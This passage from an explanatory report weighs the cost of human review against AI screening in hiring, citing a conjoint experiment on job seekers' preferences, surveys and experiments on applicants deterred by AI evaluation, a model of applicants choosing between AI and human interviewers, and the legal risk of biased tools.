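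### When a low-stakes limit is cheaper

Under a low-stakes limit, a recruiter reads all 1,000 applications for $4,000. Decision support requires the same reading. If the recruiter also spends two minutes on each applicant recording reasons that would satisfy a regulator, the cost rises to about $5,300. The employer must also pay for notices, any required audit and the scoring software.

Fully documented decision support is therefore the more expensive arrangement unless the score saves reading time or improves the choices. It can improve them when the AI supplies new information, as the interview reports at micro1 did. If the AI only scores a CV that the recruiter will read anyway, the employer may be paying extra without any benefit.

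An employer that lets AI reject people and reviews only the top 100 and a random 100 saves $3,200 per 1,000 applicants, or $3.20 each. If compliance costs $8,600 a year, the average in California's estimate, the employer breaks even at about 2,700 applicants a year. Below that number, the low-stakes limit is cheaper. Each further $3,200 a year in software or audit fees raises the break-even point by 1,000 applicants.

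This comparison assumes that the AI and the recruiter choose equally well. If the AI chooses better, as GPT-4 seems to have done in Ghana, the low-stakes limit also makes the employer miss some good hires.

### Whether applicants value more than error correction

Applicants' reactions also matter, because an employer can't hire someone who never applies. In 2026, Wang and colleagues tested whether job seekers want human review only because it corrects mistakes. They showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems and asked which in each pair they would prefer to be evaluated by. The systems varied at random in who decided, how often they wrongly rejected qualified people, and which safeguards they offered. This method, called a conjoint experiment, shows how much each feature affects people's choices.

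| Change to the system | Effect on the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a person decides, instead of AI alone | +28.7 points |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +28.5 points |
| AI screens first and a person decides among the rest, instead of AI alone | +25.7 points |
| A person re-reviews rejections on appeal | +15.6 points |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | +12.9 points |
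| The employer gives a meaningful explanation | +12.8 points |
| The system has an independent bias audit | +6.8 points |

Job seekers valued human involvement about as much as preventing two-thirds of wrongful rejections. The value they placed on an appeal barely moved between error rates of 10% and 30%, changing by 0.1 points (90% confidence interval −2.0 to 2.2). If they valued appeals only for correcting errors, that value should have risen with the error rate. The value of human involvement didn't rise either, going from 28.5 points at the lowest error rate to 23.9 at the highest, though that fall depends on the statistical model.

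Wang and colleagues conclude that applicants may value a fair procedure partly for its own sake. They also say the results could be explained by people doubting that an appeal would work in a system that made many mistakes, or taking the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system made fewer mistakes than stated. The choices were hypothetical, and the safeguards appeared to be free and instant.

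Job seekers preferred "AI suggests" to "AI screens first" by only 3 points, and this gap didn't grow with the error rate. But only "AI suggests" has a person see the applicants the AI would reject. An employer could therefore satisfy most applicants by having a person choose among those who pass the AI's screening, without protecting anyone the AI wrongly screens out.

Focus groups in the UK reacted similarly. Revealing Reality's *Understanding public perceptions towards automated decision-making in recruitment*, which the ICO commissioned, reports on 33 job seekers. Some accepted light automated filtering at the start, but all objected strongly to full automation. They thought people could use common sense and read between the lines.

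### Whether applicants stay away

Many Americans opposed AI in hiring before most of the current tools existed. Rainie, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers*, surveyed 11,004 US adults for the Pew Research Center in December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT came out. Of those surveyed, 66% would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions, and 71% opposed AI making the final decision, while 7% favored it. But 47% thought AI would be better than people at treating all applicants the same way, and 15% thought it would be worse.

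Whether a person or an AI evaluates applications affects people's actions less than their opinions. *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026) reports an online experiment in which participants wrote a job application and decided whether to submit it, with money at stake. Evaluation by ChatGPT alone reduced applications by 4.6 percentage points among women and 3.2 points among men, compared with human evaluation. Arrangements that combined ChatGPT and a person also deterred some participants, so adding a human reviewer didn't fully solve the problem.

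The people who did not apply were often strong candidates. Women who disliked competition got the highest scores of any group when ChatGPT evaluated them, but they applied least often. For the employer, losing such a person is as bad as wrongly rejecting them, and no reviewer can correct the mistake because there is no application to review.

*AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* reports a larger effect from a field experiment. Researchers told each of 4,562 jobseekers that AI, people or an unspecified source had matched them with employers. Participation was about a quarter lower among those told it was AI. By contrast, AI scoring put off few applicants in the American interview experiment, where the recorded interview itself caused most of the loss of applicants. An employer can measure the effect on its own applicants by randomly varying the wording of its notice and comparing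 the number of completed applications.

Fewer applications can also save an employer money. In the invented example, losing a quarter of the applicants reduces the cost of reading all the applications by $1,000. Whether the employer is better off depends on which applicants it loses.

### What the choice of interviewer reveals

An employer could let applicants choose between an AI interviewer and a person. PSG's trial included a group with this choice because the company's main worry about AI interviews was that applicants wouldn't turn up, Jabarian explained in Chicago Booth Review's *Are AI Interviews Better?*. Most chose the AI, and applicants rated AI interviews about as highly as human ones, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025).

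The choice itself tells the employer something, because applicants tend to pick the interviewer with whom they expect to look stronger. (At PSG, people with lower test scores more often picked the AI.) Jabarian and Reshidi used the trial's data to model what happens if recruiters act on this, as Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes:

- If the employer ignores the choice, applicants gain and the employer loses, because it hires more people, including more who are a poor match.
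- If the employer secretly uses the choice as evidence, it hires more accurately. Strong applicants gain and weaker ones lose.
- If applicants know that the employer uses it, the employer and strong applicants gain slightly, and weaker applicants are still worse off than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random.

These results come from a model fitted to one company's applicants, and PSG did not test the three policies against each other. The results still suggest that offering a human option may have drawbacks for applicants. An employer that offers one for fairness should hide the applicant's choice from whoever makes the hiring decision, because asking for a person, or failing to ask for one, could count against the applicant.

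### Bias and what money leaves out

Bias raises e for one group of applicants, so the employer loses good people from that group, and it also exposes the employer to legal claims. In 2023, iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a federal age-discrimination claim over automatic rejections. That amount would have paid for over 91,000 six-minute reviews.

If a biased tool gives an employer a 1% chance each year of a settlement that size, the expected cost is $3,650 a year, almost the same as reading the 900 rejections once. But reading them reduces the legal risk only if the reviewer corrects the bias, and reviewers in the American CV experiment mostly copied it. Comparing selection rates between groups takes an analyst a few hours and is more likely to reveal the bias. A random check of 100 rejections would turn up only five or six suitable people, too few to show whether the tool misses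 more women than men, but an employer could combine the checks from many vacancies.

The formula also treats each error as separate, but a biased tool makes the same error repeatedly. An employer may lose nothing by wrongly rejecting one applicant if it hires someone equally good. Hundreds of similar rejections can lead to a lawsuit, and if many employers use the same tool, repeated rejections can keep a person out of work for months.

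Most of that harm falls on the applicant, so it doesn't appear in the employer's accounts. The employer with 70 suitable candidates for 10 jobs can rationally leave another 50 suitable candidates rejected, although each of them lost a chance of work. Official estimates don't measure this harm either. The California Privacy Protection Agency calculates that its whole package of rules will bring $282 billion in benefits over ten years, but all of that comes from preventing losses to cybercrime. The agency puts no dollar value on telling applicants that software rejected them, or on giving them a person to appeal to.
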